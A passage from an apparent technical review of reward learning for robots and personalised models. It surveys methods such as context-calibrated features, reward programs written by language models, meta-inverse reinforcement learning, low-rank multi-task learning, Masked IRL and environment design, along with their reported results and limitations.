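The experts who taught these features knew how the algorithm worked. In a separate study, 12 people with technical backgrounds taught features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. When the robot lacked only one feature, the features these people taught still led to better rewards than the deep method. When the robot had to build the whole reward from the taught features, those features gave no reliable advantage. The deep method had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from expert demonstrations on the physical arm, but the result suggests that errors in several features can cancel the benefit of having them.

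Teaching features separately doesn't remove spurious correlations. Bobu and colleagues' networks had trouble learning from positions and orientations together because the two were correlated in the traces, so the researchers trained each feature on only one of them.

The structured reward also leaves out any feature that nobody taught. If the person never mentions violins, the robot ignores them. Bobu and colleagues provide a partial safeguard, but it works only once the robot is in use and someone has seen it do something wrong. When the person pushes the arm, the robot calculates the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. If the real push was much larger, the person was probably correcting something else, and the robot asks for traces of a new feature.

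A taught feature can also be too general. If a person teaches the feature "distance from the laptop" while imagining the gripper carrying coffee, a reward that only adds up the features will keep an empty gripper just as far from the laptop.

### Features that depend on context

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, deal with this last problem by letting the context reshape each feature before the reward adds them up:

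R(s) = θ₁φ′₁(s) + θ₂φ′₂(s) + … + θₖφ′ₖ(s)

Each calibrated feature φ′ᵢ is a small neural network that takes the original feature φᵢ and the full state as inputs. The calibrated stove distance should be high only far from the stove when the stove is hot, and the same everywhere when it is cold, because distance then no longer matters. The weight θ, which expresses how much the person cares about safety around the stove, stays the same in both cases. Calibrating laptop distance by how full the cup is would represent the interaction between coffee and laptops in the same way.

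The person teaches a calibrated feature by answering questions about that feature alone. For each question, the person compares two states and picks the one in which the robot better respects, say, distance from the stove. The person can also answer that the two are equal, which teaches the robot that distance doesn't matter when the stove is cold.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested the method with simulated people in three tabletop tasks, in which a robot carried a block, a cup or a utensil. Each task had three features, and the researchers asked 100 questions about each feature, or 300 per task. They trained the three networks separately, then froze them and learned ten new rewards on top of them, each from a handful of ordinary comparisons between states. The new rewards combined the same three features with different weights.

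The strongest alternative also used 300 questions, but learned a shared representation from comparisons made under several rewards. The table shows how often each learned reward picked the better of two unseen states when context affected all three features.

| Task | Calibrated features, 5 comparisons | Best alternative, 5 comparisons | Calibrated features, 10 comparisons | Best alternative, 10 comparisons |
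|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 80.8% | 74.2% | 84.8% | 77.3% |
| Cup | 80.7% | 71.4% | 82.4% | 72.6% |
| Utensil | 79.3% | 75.4% | 82.3% | 77.5% |

The separately trained features therefore worked together under weights that none of them had been trained for. When context affected only one feature, the advantage was up to 15 percentage points.

These results come from favourable conditions. The simulated people's rewards were weighted sums of calibrated features, which matched the assumed structure exactly. The test states also came from the same mixture of contexts as the training states. The experiment measured transfer to new trade-offs between familiar features but did not test contexts missing from the training data.

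The method failed in a context that was nearly missing from the data by accident. The simulated people didn't care about distance when the stove was completely off, but cared as soon as it was slightly warm. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues drew the stove's heat at random between 0 and 1, so it was almost never exactly 0. The network did not learn that distance is irrelevant when the stove is off, and it made the same mistake with an empty cup. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute this to random sampling that misses important regions. They did not see the problem in a study with real people, where the stove had a few fixed settings, including "off".

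Twelve people took part in that study, and each answered 100 questions about each of two features. Their ratings of how well the robot had captured their preferences rose from 12.3 out of 28 with the original features to 22.3 after 50 questions, then levelled off at 22.7 after 100. Seven of the 12 gave the same general rule for the stove, that the robot should stay further away when it is hotter, but one of the others wanted an exception whenever the robot held a spatula. An engineer who built the majority's rule into every robot would miss such exceptions.

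Calibration also assumes that context changes a feature in the same way in every task. A robot that keeps its gripper from overheating should stay further from a stove as the stove gets hotter. A robot that keeps a plate of food warm might do best close to a warm stove but further from a hot one. Changing the weight on a single calibrated feature can't produce both patterns.

### Rewards written as programs

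A program can express rules that no weighted sum of the current features can, such as opening the red door before the blue one. *GRACE* (Generating Rewards As CodE; Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to search for a Python program that explains the demonstrations.

The language model receives expert and random trajectories and writes a first set of reward programs. A score based on the AIRL classifier measures how well each program gives high rewards to expert states and low rewards to the others. The search then picks programs to improve, favouring those with higher scores. The language model receives each program's code and the states it rewarded incorrectly, then writes a corrected version. The search keeps the best programs for the next round. Optionally, an agent trains on the best reward program, and its trajectories are added to the negative examples.

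Sapora and colleagues tested the method on 20 levels of BabyAI, a collection of small grid worlds with written instructions. They wrote three of the levels themselves so that the language model could not have seen solutions to them. They trained some agents with the reward program found from eight expert trajectories and others with a reward network trained adversarially on 2,000. The table shows success rates for some of the levels.

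| Task | True reward | Program, 8 demonstrations | Network, 2,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 100% | 35% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 79% | 35% | 20% |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| Sort two balls into the right rooms (new) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One reward for many tasks | 95% | 92% | 31% |

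BabyAI generates its layouts at random, so the programs did generalise to new arrangements of objects. But the comparison with the network overstates the benefit of writing rewards as code, because the programs read a grid of numbers that gives the type and colour of every object, while the network had to work from images.

The three new levels provide little evidence of how well the method copes with unfamiliar tasks. Two were so hard that agents rarely or never succeeded even with the true reward. On the third, the agent with the program's reward succeeded less than half as often as an agent with the true reward.

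On the levels with two doors, the language model often wrote programs that ignored the order in which the doors had to open. For the sorting task, its programs sometimes checked whether the agent had picked up and dropped both balls but not where it had dropped them. Such programs can perfectly separate the expert from a random agent, because a random agent will rarely open both doors in either order. Sapora and colleagues say that adding a relevant counterexample or treating everything a trained agent does as a negative example easily fixes these errors, but they did neither on these levels.

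A program's behaviour in new situations can depend on details that the demonstrations never tested. One version of the BabyAI code searched the instruction for "ball" and "box" and assumed the target was a key if it found neither. This fails when an instruction names another kind of object. An advantage of code is that an engineer can read it and notice such a line before the robot acts on it.

A reward function written as code can also fail to capture the purpose of a task. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the search produced a program that rewards some numbers in the state for being negative and others for being positive because, according to its comments, those signs are typical of expert states. An agent trained on this reward scored 2,143, close to the 2,212 scored by an agent trained on the true reward. However, the program would reward the wrong states if a longer leg or a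 slope changed which signs go with good hopping. A neural reward that marks the states the expert visited has the same weakness.

### Measuring progress by the motion of objects

GRACE's programs work poorly on images, because recognising a box in an image with Python code is much harder than checking a grid for the number that means "box". *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces FLORA, a method that gives the program a simpler description of what the camera sees. FLORA tracks points on the gripper, the object and the target in three dimensions and expresses their positions relative to the objects. This description leaves out colour, texture and camera angle, so the program receives nearly identical input for two scenes with the same arrangement.

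FLORA learns from five demonstrations. A language model writes a program that turns the tracked points into a measure of progress, and a numerical search tunes its thresholds and other constants. A good program should give values that rise over each demonstration and identify which stage of the task the robot has reached. The search tunes the constants on three demonstrations and also uses the other two to choose between programs.

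FLORA then adds the progress measure to the reward as potential shaping, along with bonuses for reaching milestones. This shaping can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. A separate signal still indicates whether the robot has succeeded. FLORA learns how far along a task is, whereas most methods in this report learn how a person trades one concern against another.

Xu and colleagues tested whether FLORA's reward ranked successful, partly successful and random attempts in the same order as a simulator's built-in reward. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. On eight simulated tasks, FLORA scored 0.80 in the original setting, 0.57 when they moved the objects and gripper by 40 centimetres, 0.67 when they rotated the camera by 30 degrees, and 0.53 when they changed the objects' colour and size. The best alternative scored between 0.40 and 0.53 in the four settings.

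They also froze a reward for opening a box with a real robot arm and used it to train new policies for 30 minutes in changed situations. In 20 attempts per situation, the policies succeeded 20 and 19 times after two shifts in position, compared with 10 and 0 times for policies trained with the strongest competing reward. The success counts were 15 versus 2 with the camera moved by nearly 45 degrees, and 18 and 17 versus 0 and 0 with two new boxes.

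Xu and colleagues removed or changed parts of the design one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The progress score in the table measures how steadily the reward rises during successful attempts.

| Version | Progress, original positions | Ranking, original positions | Progress, new positions | Ranking, new positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Neural network instead of program | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
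| No object-centred coordinates | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Three demonstrations | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Ten demonstrations | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Stage labels from people | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.68 |

Replacing the program with a neural network cut the ranking score, which Xu and colleagues describe as the ability to discriminate between attempts, from 0.80 to 0.60 in the original positions and from 0.57 to 0.52 in new ones. However, the network tracked successful attempts better than the program did. All five demonstrations succeeded, so the network could learn that progress rises with time without learning to recognise failure.

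Xu and colleagues call the program's built-in geometry the decisive factor in preventing the reward from memorising a few demonstrations. The results support this for the original positions, but in new positions, removing the object-centred coordinates lowered performance by 0.10, while removing the program lowered it by 0.05. Better stage labels helped more than either the coordinates or the program. The choice of coordinates, which an engineer makes before learning starts, seems to account for more of the transfer than the form of the function.

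Neither part can replace varied demonstrations. In a lever-pulling task, Xu and colleagues collected five demonstrations that covered the full range of positions, half of it or an eighth of it. As the range narrowed, the ranking score in new positions fell from 0.92 to 0.71 and then to 0.17. In the original setting it stayed between 0.88 and 0.92, so an engineer who tested only there would have missed the drop. When the demonstrations cover a narrow range, a program with constants that happen to suit that range can fit them as well as one that works everywhere.

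FLORA also assumes that progress never has to be undone. If a peg jams in a hole, the robot must pull it back and try again, but pulling it back lowers the reward. In theory, shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but a robot that is still learning may avoid pulling the peg back.

The order of steps causes a related problem. Someone can attach the four legs of a table in any order, but if every demonstration uses the same order, FLORA may discourage the others. GRACE made the opposite mistake when it ignored the order of the doors. Both mistakes are possible because demonstrations that all follow one order fit a program that requires that order as well as one that ignores it.

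## Learning the prior from other tasks and from language models

Several methods learn the prior from related tasks, so that an engineer doesn't have to guess it. For example, even if every demonstration attaches a table's legs in the same order, recordings of people assembling chairs and stools might show that the order doesn't matter, because some of those people probably used a different order. Other methods use a language model, whose training text covers far more objects and tasks than any set of demonstrations.

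### A starting point learned from earlier tasks

Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it can be impractical to record all the variation a robot will meet, such as every type of door. To learn new tasks quickly, their method uses many training tasks to search for initial parameters from which a small update, based on a few demonstrations, gives a good reward network for any of those tasks. They used the method to recover rewards from images for new tasks, and they compare it to learning a prior.

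A meta-learned reward network differs most clearly from a randomly initialised one on features that don't appear in the new demonstrations. If no demonstration contains a violin, the network's violin parameters keep their initial values, which are normally random. A meta-learned network starts from values that worked in earlier tasks, so a violin affects the reward as it did in those tasks.

A Gaussian prior shows how much this can help. In the new household, laptops always sit on a stack of papers, with a combined effect of −3. Suppose that earlier households had some bare laptops and some loose papers, and that across them the laptop weight had a mean of −2 and a variance of 1, while the papers weight had a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.25. A prior with these values predicts a combined effect of −2, leaving a difference of −1. The learner divides this difference in proportion to the variances,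 adding −0.8 to the laptop weight and −0.2 to the papers weight. The most probable weights are then −2.8 and −0.2, compared with −1.5 each under a prior centred on zero. The separation comes entirely from the earlier households, because the new one provides no evidence about which object matters.

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) uses one reward function for all tasks, with an extra input that describes the current task. The learner infers this input from a demonstration. Methods of this kind usually have to run an agent in every training environment. According to Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, a meta-learned reward also needs a lot of fine-tuning on an unseen task.

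Gui and Doshi instead look for what two or more versions of a task have in common. For example, simulated ants with different legs disabled move their legs differently, but their torsos move in much the same way. A reward based on the torso could therefore train an ant with another pair of legs disabled. They report that their learned rewards produced the right behaviour in unseen versions of several simulated tasks, which they describe as toy domains.

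### A few demonstrations and hundreds of related ones

*Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) removes the need to run an agent in the earlier tasks' environments. This is useful when, for example, an engineer has recordings of robots cleaning many furnished rooms but cannot rebuild the rooms. The method uses 200 recordings from each of several related tasks and 2 to 25 from the new task. The agent then practises only in the new task's environment.

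One of the reward's two parts is a discriminator, a classifier shared by all the tasks. It takes a whole demonstration and a single step, and estimates the probability that the step came from an expert at the demonstrated task. In training, a correct match pairs a demonstration with an expert step from the same task. A mismatch pairs it with an expert step from another task or with a step taken by the agent. The discriminator therefore has to use the demonstration to identify the task.

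Its output gives little guidance when the agent has strayed far from anything an expert would do. The other part of the reward, a proximity function p, estimates how many steps it would take to get back. Training holds p at 0 in the expert's states and makes it as large as possible in the states the agent visits, subject to

p(sₜ) ≤ p(sₜ₊₁) + ζ

where ζ is the cost of one step. Liu and Zhang compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, where the shortest chain limits the distance between them. Here, the shortest route back to the expert's states limits p. The full reward is

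R = d(sₜ, aₜ) + λ[p(sₜ) − p(sₜ₊₁)]

where d is the discriminator's output. With their settings of ζ = 0.001 and λ = 100, getting one step closer to the expert's states adds 0.1. Without discounting, the second term is potential shaping once p has settled, so it doesn't change which policy is best. Anything the agent learns from the related tasks about what to aim for has to come through the discriminator.

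In one test, the robot had to put a purple block on a blue one. The related tasks were purple on green, black on blue and green on white, so purple had been the block to lift and blue had been the base, but never in the same task. The table shows success rates for this and four of the other eight tasks, averaged over five training runs. The last column gives the best success rate among nine other methods on each task.

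| Task | Demonstrations of the task | Liu and Zhang's method | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach one of four balls in a maze | 2 | 94.1% | 96.0% |
| Put the purple block on the blue one | 25 | 61.6% | 25.9% |
| Open a drawer | 5 | 94.1% | 66.4% |
| Slide a plate back | 5 | 63.9% | 35.5% |
| Press a button behind a wall | 10 | 90.5% | 69.0% |

Across all nine tasks, the method succeeded 81.2% of the time on average, 24.7 percentage points more than the best other method for each task. The 2019 method of Yu and colleagues averaged only 11.0%, which Liu and Zhang attribute to how much training it needs across many environments, given a fixed training budget. Some results are imprecise. For example, the 95% confidence interval for block stacking extends about 20 points either way.

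Without the related demonstrations, the method usually did about as well as with the proximity function alone, so most of the discriminator's benefit came from the other tasks. In block stacking, performance improved when the shared data grew from two tasks to four, but not from four to eight.

Liu and Zhang acknowledge that their reward can't train a new policy from scratch, because it develops together with the original policy. It would therefore fail the test McKinney and colleagues recommend. The experiments show that related demonstrations help an agent master a new task, but an engineer couldn't use the resulting reward elsewhere.

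### Pooling the behaviour of many people

Commuters differ in how much they care about speed, cost and crowding, and each uses only a small part of the rail network. If a line closes, a planner needs to know how each of them will behave at stations they have never used. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address this problem by assuming that people's behaviour varies in only a few ways. For person i, the log-probability of action a in state s, minus that of a reference action, is

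θᵢ(s, a) = wᵢ₁φ₁(s, a) + wᵢ₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wᵢₖφₖ(s, a)

Each person's reward is a weighted sum of the same k functions φ, with weights specific to that person. The matrix of rewards, with a row for each person and a column for each state–action pair, therefore has rank at most k. Shehab and colleagues make a similar assumption about how one agent's rewards change over time. Tran and colleagues apply the assumption to the behaviour of many agents, so an engineer can check it against recordings.

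For example, suppose k = 2 and the reference action at one station is taking the slow train. Ana has weights (1, 0), and her log-odds of taking the express there are −2. Ben has weights (0, 1), and his are −1. So φ₁ = −2 and φ₂ = −1 for the express. Carla has never used the station, but her choices elsewhere show that her weights are (1, 2). Her log-odds should be −2 + 2 × (−1) = −4, so she would take the express about 2% of the time.

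The prediction fails if the people using the station are too similar. If their weights were (1, 0) and (2, 0), we could learn nothing about φ₂ from their choices, even if a thousand more people like them used the station. Tran and colleagues prove that the method loses its guarantee unless the people who visit each state together vary in all k directions. This resembles the earlier span condition, but with differences between people instead of differences between trajectories.

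They tested the condition by deleting recordings of the people who contributed most to one direction of variation in certain states. The error in that direction grew as they deleted more. Deleting the same number of recordings without targeting those people increased the error much less, so the loss of variety was responsible, not the loss of data.

The learner turns behaviour into rewards using the same equation as Shehab and colleagues, which leaves a function of the state undetermined. Tran and colleagues fix this function by assuming they know the average reward of the actions in each state. In their experiments, they set this average to zero and adjusted the true rewards to match. The theory covers new environments only if the true rewards have the assumed average.

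The table shows how well the recovered rewards correlated with the true ones in states that an agent had never visited but others had. All the data came from simulations with 128 agents, which covered a driving task, a grid of four rooms with coloured objects, and a recommender system whose users grow tired of topics. One competing method fitted each agent separately, and another sorted the agents into four clusters.

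| Simulation | Decisions per agent | Low-rank method | Each agent separately | Four clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 100 | 0.84 | −0.10 | 0.82 |
| Driving | 500 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Four rooms | 100 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Four rooms | 500 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Recommender | 100 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Recommender | 500 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

With 100 decisions per agent, pooling improved most on fitting each agent separately in the driving task. With 500, it helped most in the recommender, where users who tire of a topic leave large parts of the state space unvisited. Tran and colleagues then changed the recommender to show each user's favourite topic less often, which pushed users into unfamiliar states. For every extra 10 percentage points of time in those states, two competing methods lost about 17 points of the best achievable return, while the low-rank method showed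 no clear loss.

A newcomer needs only k new weights, because the learner can keep the shared functions fixed. Learning these functions from 128 agents instead of 8 raised the correlation for newcomers by about 0.15. However, the simulated agents' rewards were weighted sums of four hidden features, which suits a method designed to find a few shared directions. Tran and colleagues have not yet tested it on real behaviour.

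### A new person as a mixture of learned features

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use a similar structure to learn what different people like in a language model's answers. People compare pairs of answers instead of giving demonstrations. The reward of answer y to prompt x for person h is

r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y)

A neural network learns the features φ from many people's comparisons, each labelled with the person who made it. For a new person, the learner keeps φ fixed and fits only the weights w_h. This is logistic regression, so a few comparisons can be enough.

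In the main experiments, each simulated person liked or disliked each of 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs, which gives 8,192 possible people. The network did not receive the 13 properties and had to learn its own features. The table shows how accurately each method predicted the choices of 500 new people after seeing ten comparisons from each person.

| Method | Accuracy |
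|---|---|
| Separate weights on features learned with people's labels | 70.5% |
| Separate weights on features learned without labels | 62.9% |
| One reward for everyone | 62.6% |
| Separate weights, with part of the feature network also refitted | 52.4% to 55.4% |

The labels were essential. If half of the people like long answers and half dislike them, their preferences cancel out, and training on the average doesn't teach the network to represent length. New weights can't restore a feature the network never learned. Refitting part of the feature network as well did even worse, probably because ten comparisons are too few to determine so many parameters.

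Barreto and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the gap between a model's training error and its error on the whole population. The bound approaches zero as the number of people grows, even with one comparison from each, but levels off above zero if only the number of comparisons per person grows. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comparison comes from a newly sampled person.

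### The feature must have mattered before

Data from other tasks or people can supply a missing preference only if the missing feature mattered in some of those cases. If no earlier household had a violin, meta-learning leaves the violin parameters as random as before. A low-rank model has no information about a room that nobody entered. Training also puts no pressure on a network to learn a feature that made no difference to any earlier choice.

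The earlier people must also have had a real choice about the feature, and the feature must have varied separately from others. If laptops sat on papers in every earlier household too, a prior learned from those households would need another prior to divide the credit between the two. Data from other tasks therefore help unless all the tasks share the same gap.

A new object may resemble familiar ones. A robot that has seen people carry cups carefully past vases and lamps could take the same care around a violin if its reward function has a feature that represents fragility. The violin must first be recognised as fragile, which a language model can do without a demonstration involving one.

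### Using an instruction to find what matters

In *Masked IRL*, Hwang and colleagues use a language model, GPT-4o, to select which parts of the scene a reward should depend on. A person gives a demonstration and an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop". Each state consists of 19 numbers: three for the gripper's position, nine for its rotation, three each for the positions of the laptop and a person, and one for the height of the table. GPT-4o receives the instruction and a description of these numbers, and marks each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). For this instruction, a correct mask keeps only the positions of the gripper and the laptop.

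A neural network then learns a reward r(s | ℓ) that depends on the state s and the instruction ℓ. Training adds a masking loss to the maximum-entropy objective:

L_mask = E[ Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)| ]

J = L_IRL + λ L_mask

Here, mⱼ is the mask for the jth number, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same state with random noise between 0 and 1 added to that number. If the number is relevant, 1 − mⱼ is 0 and the reward can depend on it without penalty. If it is irrelevant, any change the noise causes in the reward adds to the loss. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and was 10 in simulation and 1 on the real robot.

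If the reward were a weighted sum of the 19 numbers, adding noise ε to the jth number would change the reward by wⱼε. Since ε averages one half, the expected loss in each state would be half the sum of |wⱼ| over the irrelevant numbers. This has the same form as the penalty from a Laplace prior, except that it applies only to the weights the language model marked as irrelevant.

The penalty can separate features that always occur together. Suppose the state also included the position of the papers under the laptop, and the demonstrations fixed the combined effect at −3. The instruction mentions only the laptop, so the penalty would apply only to the papers' weight. The best fit would then be −3 for the laptop and 0 for the papers. More demonstrations from the same rooms could not establish this split.

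Hwang and colleagues tested the method on their mug-delivery task. The 242 possible preferences combine five features: distances to the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the angle of the mug. The network had to learn these features from the 19 numbers.

In simulation, the researchers trained the network on 40 preferences, then fine-tuned it on 30 test preferences. They measured how often the learned reward picked the better of two new trajectories with objects in new positions. Masked IRL needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations to reach similar accuracy to an earlier method that gave the network the instruction but no mask. But the fine-tuning used demonstrations of the test preferences, so this result shows how quickly the network learns a new preference, not how well it works from an instruction alone.

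The real-robot test did measure that, using 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences that two experts recorded by guiding an arm by hand. The network was not fine-tuned on the test preferences. The robot used the learned reward to choose from a set of recorded trajectories. The gap between its choices and the best available trajectory was 44.8% smaller than with the earlier method, or 59.4% smaller when perfect masks replaced the language model's.

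These were new combinations of familiar features. If a scene had included a violin, the 19 numbers in the state would not have represented it, so the language model could not have marked it as relevant. An engineer would have to add the violin's position to the state, and the network would still need some evidence about how to value it.

### Vague instructions and mistaken masks

People often give incomplete instructions, such as "Stay away" without naming an object, or just "Table". Hwang and colleagues give GPT-5 such an instruction, along with the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. GPT-5 compares the two paths and suggests a fuller instruction. For example, if the demonstrated path bends around the laptop, "Stay away" becomes "Stay away from the laptop". Maximum-entropy IRL similarly compares what the person did with what they could have done.

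In a test with six simple preferences, the suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. The table shows the quality of the resulting masks. Precision is the share of numbers the mask marked as relevant that were relevant, recall is the share of relevant numbers that the mask marked, and F1 combines the two.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
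| Clarified by the language model | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Clear from the start | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

Clarifying an instruction removed many irrelevant numbers from the mask, but also a few relevant ones. Removing a relevant number is usually worse than keeping an irrelevant one, because it can prevent the network from learning what the person actually cares about. With an irrelevant number in the mask, the network can still learn a spurious feature, as it could have without a mask.

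A hard mask makes this error permanent because it replaces every number marked irrelevant with zero before the network receives the state. If it wrongly removes the laptop's position, no number of demonstrations can teach the network to avoid the laptop. The masking loss only penalises the reward for depending on that position, so strong enough evidence can overcome the mistake, just as repeated refusals overcame the Laplace prior in the violin example.

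The experiments support this explanation. With perfect masks, both versions did better than the method without masks. With the language model's masks, the soft version still did better than that method, but the hard version did poorly, especially with more demonstrations.

### Conventional priors and unusual people

A prior based on what most people want may be wrong about someone who wants something else. Suppose the reward weight for passing over a laptop had a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in earlier households, but a new person doesn't mind passing over laptops. Given two routes that differ only in whether they pass over the laptop, this person chooses each half the time.

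| Choices observed | Most probable laptop weight | Predicted chance of passing over the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5% |
| 10 | −2.04 | 12% |
| 100 | −0.42 | 40% |

A prior centred on zero would have been right from the start. The conventional prior needs about a hundred choices to bring the weight close to zero, and if the person never has a chance to pass over a laptop, the weight stays at −3.

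Language models may be even harder to correct. Barreto and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten comparisons from each simulated person and asked them to predict another. Their accuracy was close to chance, while the learned features gave 70.5% accuracy with the same ten comparisons. Barreto and colleagues suspect that the language models ignored the examples and relied on their default preferences. In a follow-up test with a person who cared only about how helpful an answer was, Gemini scored 63.4% without examples and 62.0% with ten. It did better than chance because this person's preferences were closer to its defaults.

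This evidence is limited because the 13 properties were artificial, the researchers used only one style of prompt, and both language models date from 2024, so newer ones may make better use of examples. Still, a language model can predict an ordinary person's choices well without learning anything from that person, so engineers should also test it on people with unusual tastes.

The risk is greater when the language model writes the whole reward program, because it has more opportunity to introduce assumptions. In Masked IRL, the language model only identifies which parts of the state matter, and the network learns from demonstrations whether the person wants more or less of each feature. Half of the nonzero weights in the 242 preferences are for getting closer to something, such as holding the mug near a person's face, so the tests were not limited to conventional wishes.

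Even a mask can encode a convention, such as how to measure distance. Under the prompt used to clarify instructions, the language model measures distance from a laptop horizontally, because a laptop is low. In one of the prompt's examples, a path goes high above the table and over the laptop, and "Stay away" is interpreted as "Stay away from the table". Someone who lifted the cup high to protect the laptop would therefore get a reward that doesn't take the laptop into account.

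A prior centred on zero also makes assumptions about people, so removing the learned prior would not make the learner neutral. A single reward for everyone can treat unusual people even worse. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a question where 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A model that always gives the majority's answer always gives the other 49% the answer they like less. In their experiments, the advantage of personal weights over a single reward grew as people's preferences became more varied.

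Learned priors therefore seem most useful when they are wide enough for a person's own behaviour to correct them. A wide prior doesn't help with a feature that this behaviour never tests, because the prior's average for that feature is still the one learned from earlier people. None of these experiments measured how often that average is wrong for someone with unusual preferences.

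## Seeking the missing evidence and acting without it

When the demonstrations don't show how much a feature matters, the prior determines its weight in the learned reward. An engineer can then seek more evidence, by choosing a room for new demonstrations or a question to ask that would help reveal the weight, or make the robot plan cautiously to account for its uncertainty.

### When a second room helps

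Suppose the learner has narrowed the candidates to two reward functions. One gives the laptop a weight of −3 and the papers 0, and the other swaps these weights. Observing the person in a room with a laptop without papers can distinguish the two, but only if they would lead the person to act differently there.

The table shows how often a maximum-entropy person passes over a bare laptop when the alternative is a way around it.

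| Reward lost by going around | Passes over if the laptop weight is 0 | Passes over if the laptop weight is −3 |
|---|---|---|
| −6 (going around is better anyway) | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 18% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.91% |

All four rooms contain a bare laptop, but in the first and last the person does nearly the same thing under either reward, so the learner would need hundreds or thousands of recordings to tell the two rewards apart. In the third room, a few recordings are enough.

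*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier span condition to several environments. It proves that a second environment can rule out rewards that unlimited feedback in the first cannot, provided the second allows a comparison outside the first one's span. Its example is a pair of grids with the same two kinds of cell in different layouts. A reward taught in the first grid works in both, but a reward taught in the second may fail in the first, so one well-chosen environment can be more useful for teaching than several others.

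### How different the environments have to be

Demonstrations from two environments leave the reward ambiguous only up to changes that wouldn't affect the expert's policy in either environment. If the only such changes add the same constant to every reward, the expert's exact policies in the two environments determine everything about the reward that matters for behaviour.

In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this condition is too weak when the learner has only a finite number of demonstrations. They describe an agent that moves between two places, A and B, and earns a reward of 1 for each step in B. In one environment it lands in A three quarters of the time, whatever it does. In another it lands in A a quarter of the time, or slightly more often if it takes one particular action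 in A. The expert's choices hardly matter in either environment, so it acts almost at random, and a reward of −1 for B fits its behaviour nearly as well as the true reward. The two environments still meet the condition, however small that one action's effect is. In a third environment, where the agent can choose whether to stay in B, the reversed reward favours leaving B.

They replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. The undetectable changes in each environment form a subspace, and any two of these subspaces share the constants. The second principal angle between them, θ₂, measures how close they come to sharing another direction. If each expert falls short of the best possible behaviour under the learned reward by at most ε̂, then the loss in any new environment is at most

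ε̂ / (C sin²(θ₂/2))

where C depends on the problem. Reducing the angle from 60 to 6 degrees makes this limit about 91 times larger. To restore it, the learner must make ε̂ 91 times smaller, which takes roughly 8,000 times as many demonstrations according to the paper's own bound. These are worst-case figures, and C can be so small that the guarantee has little practical use.

The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the effect on a grid where wind sometimes pushed the agent one extra cell, north for one expert and east for the other. Stronger wind widened the angle, and the learned reward then transferred better to a grid with a south wind and to a windless grid with relabelled controls. They also prove that a reward learned in one environment transfers to others that are similar enough. Their theory assumes that every state has some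 minimum chance of being visited, so it does not cover a violin that neither environment contains.

### Letting the learner choose the room

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner pick where the expert gives the next demonstration. The learner chooses the environment T that solves

max over T of min over π of E[V*(R, T) − V(π, R, T)]

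Here V(π, R, T) is the value of policy π under reward R in environment T, V* is the best possible value, and the average is over the rewards that remain plausible. For each environment, the learner finds the policy with the smallest average loss. It then requests a demonstration in the environment where this smallest average loss is largest.

If the two laptop rewards are equally likely, a room with the laptop on its papers scores zero, because the same route is best under both. In a room with a bare laptop and a way around that loses 1.5, each route has an even chance of being 1.5 worse than the other, so the score is 0.75. If the way around loses only 0.1, the robot can take it at an average loss of 0.05. The rule therefore picks the 1.5 room, which is also where the person's behaviour differed clearly in the table above. It ignores uncertainty that affects no decision in any available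 environment. Once the score is zero in every environment, planning with the average reward is optimal in all of them.

The first test was a maze with three goals and strips of lava, where the learner could add or move walls. In a fixed maze, the expert always went to the nearest goal, so the learner never found the other two. With two demonstrations in each of three mazes it chose, the learner located all three goals and most of the lava, but three randomly generated mazes were not enough.

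Kleine Buening and colleagues gave each method 50 demonstrations on harder control tasks, then trained new policies on the learned rewards in ten environments where the expert had never acted. They scored performance on a scale where 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches the expert.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
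| Hopping robot | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| Running cheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
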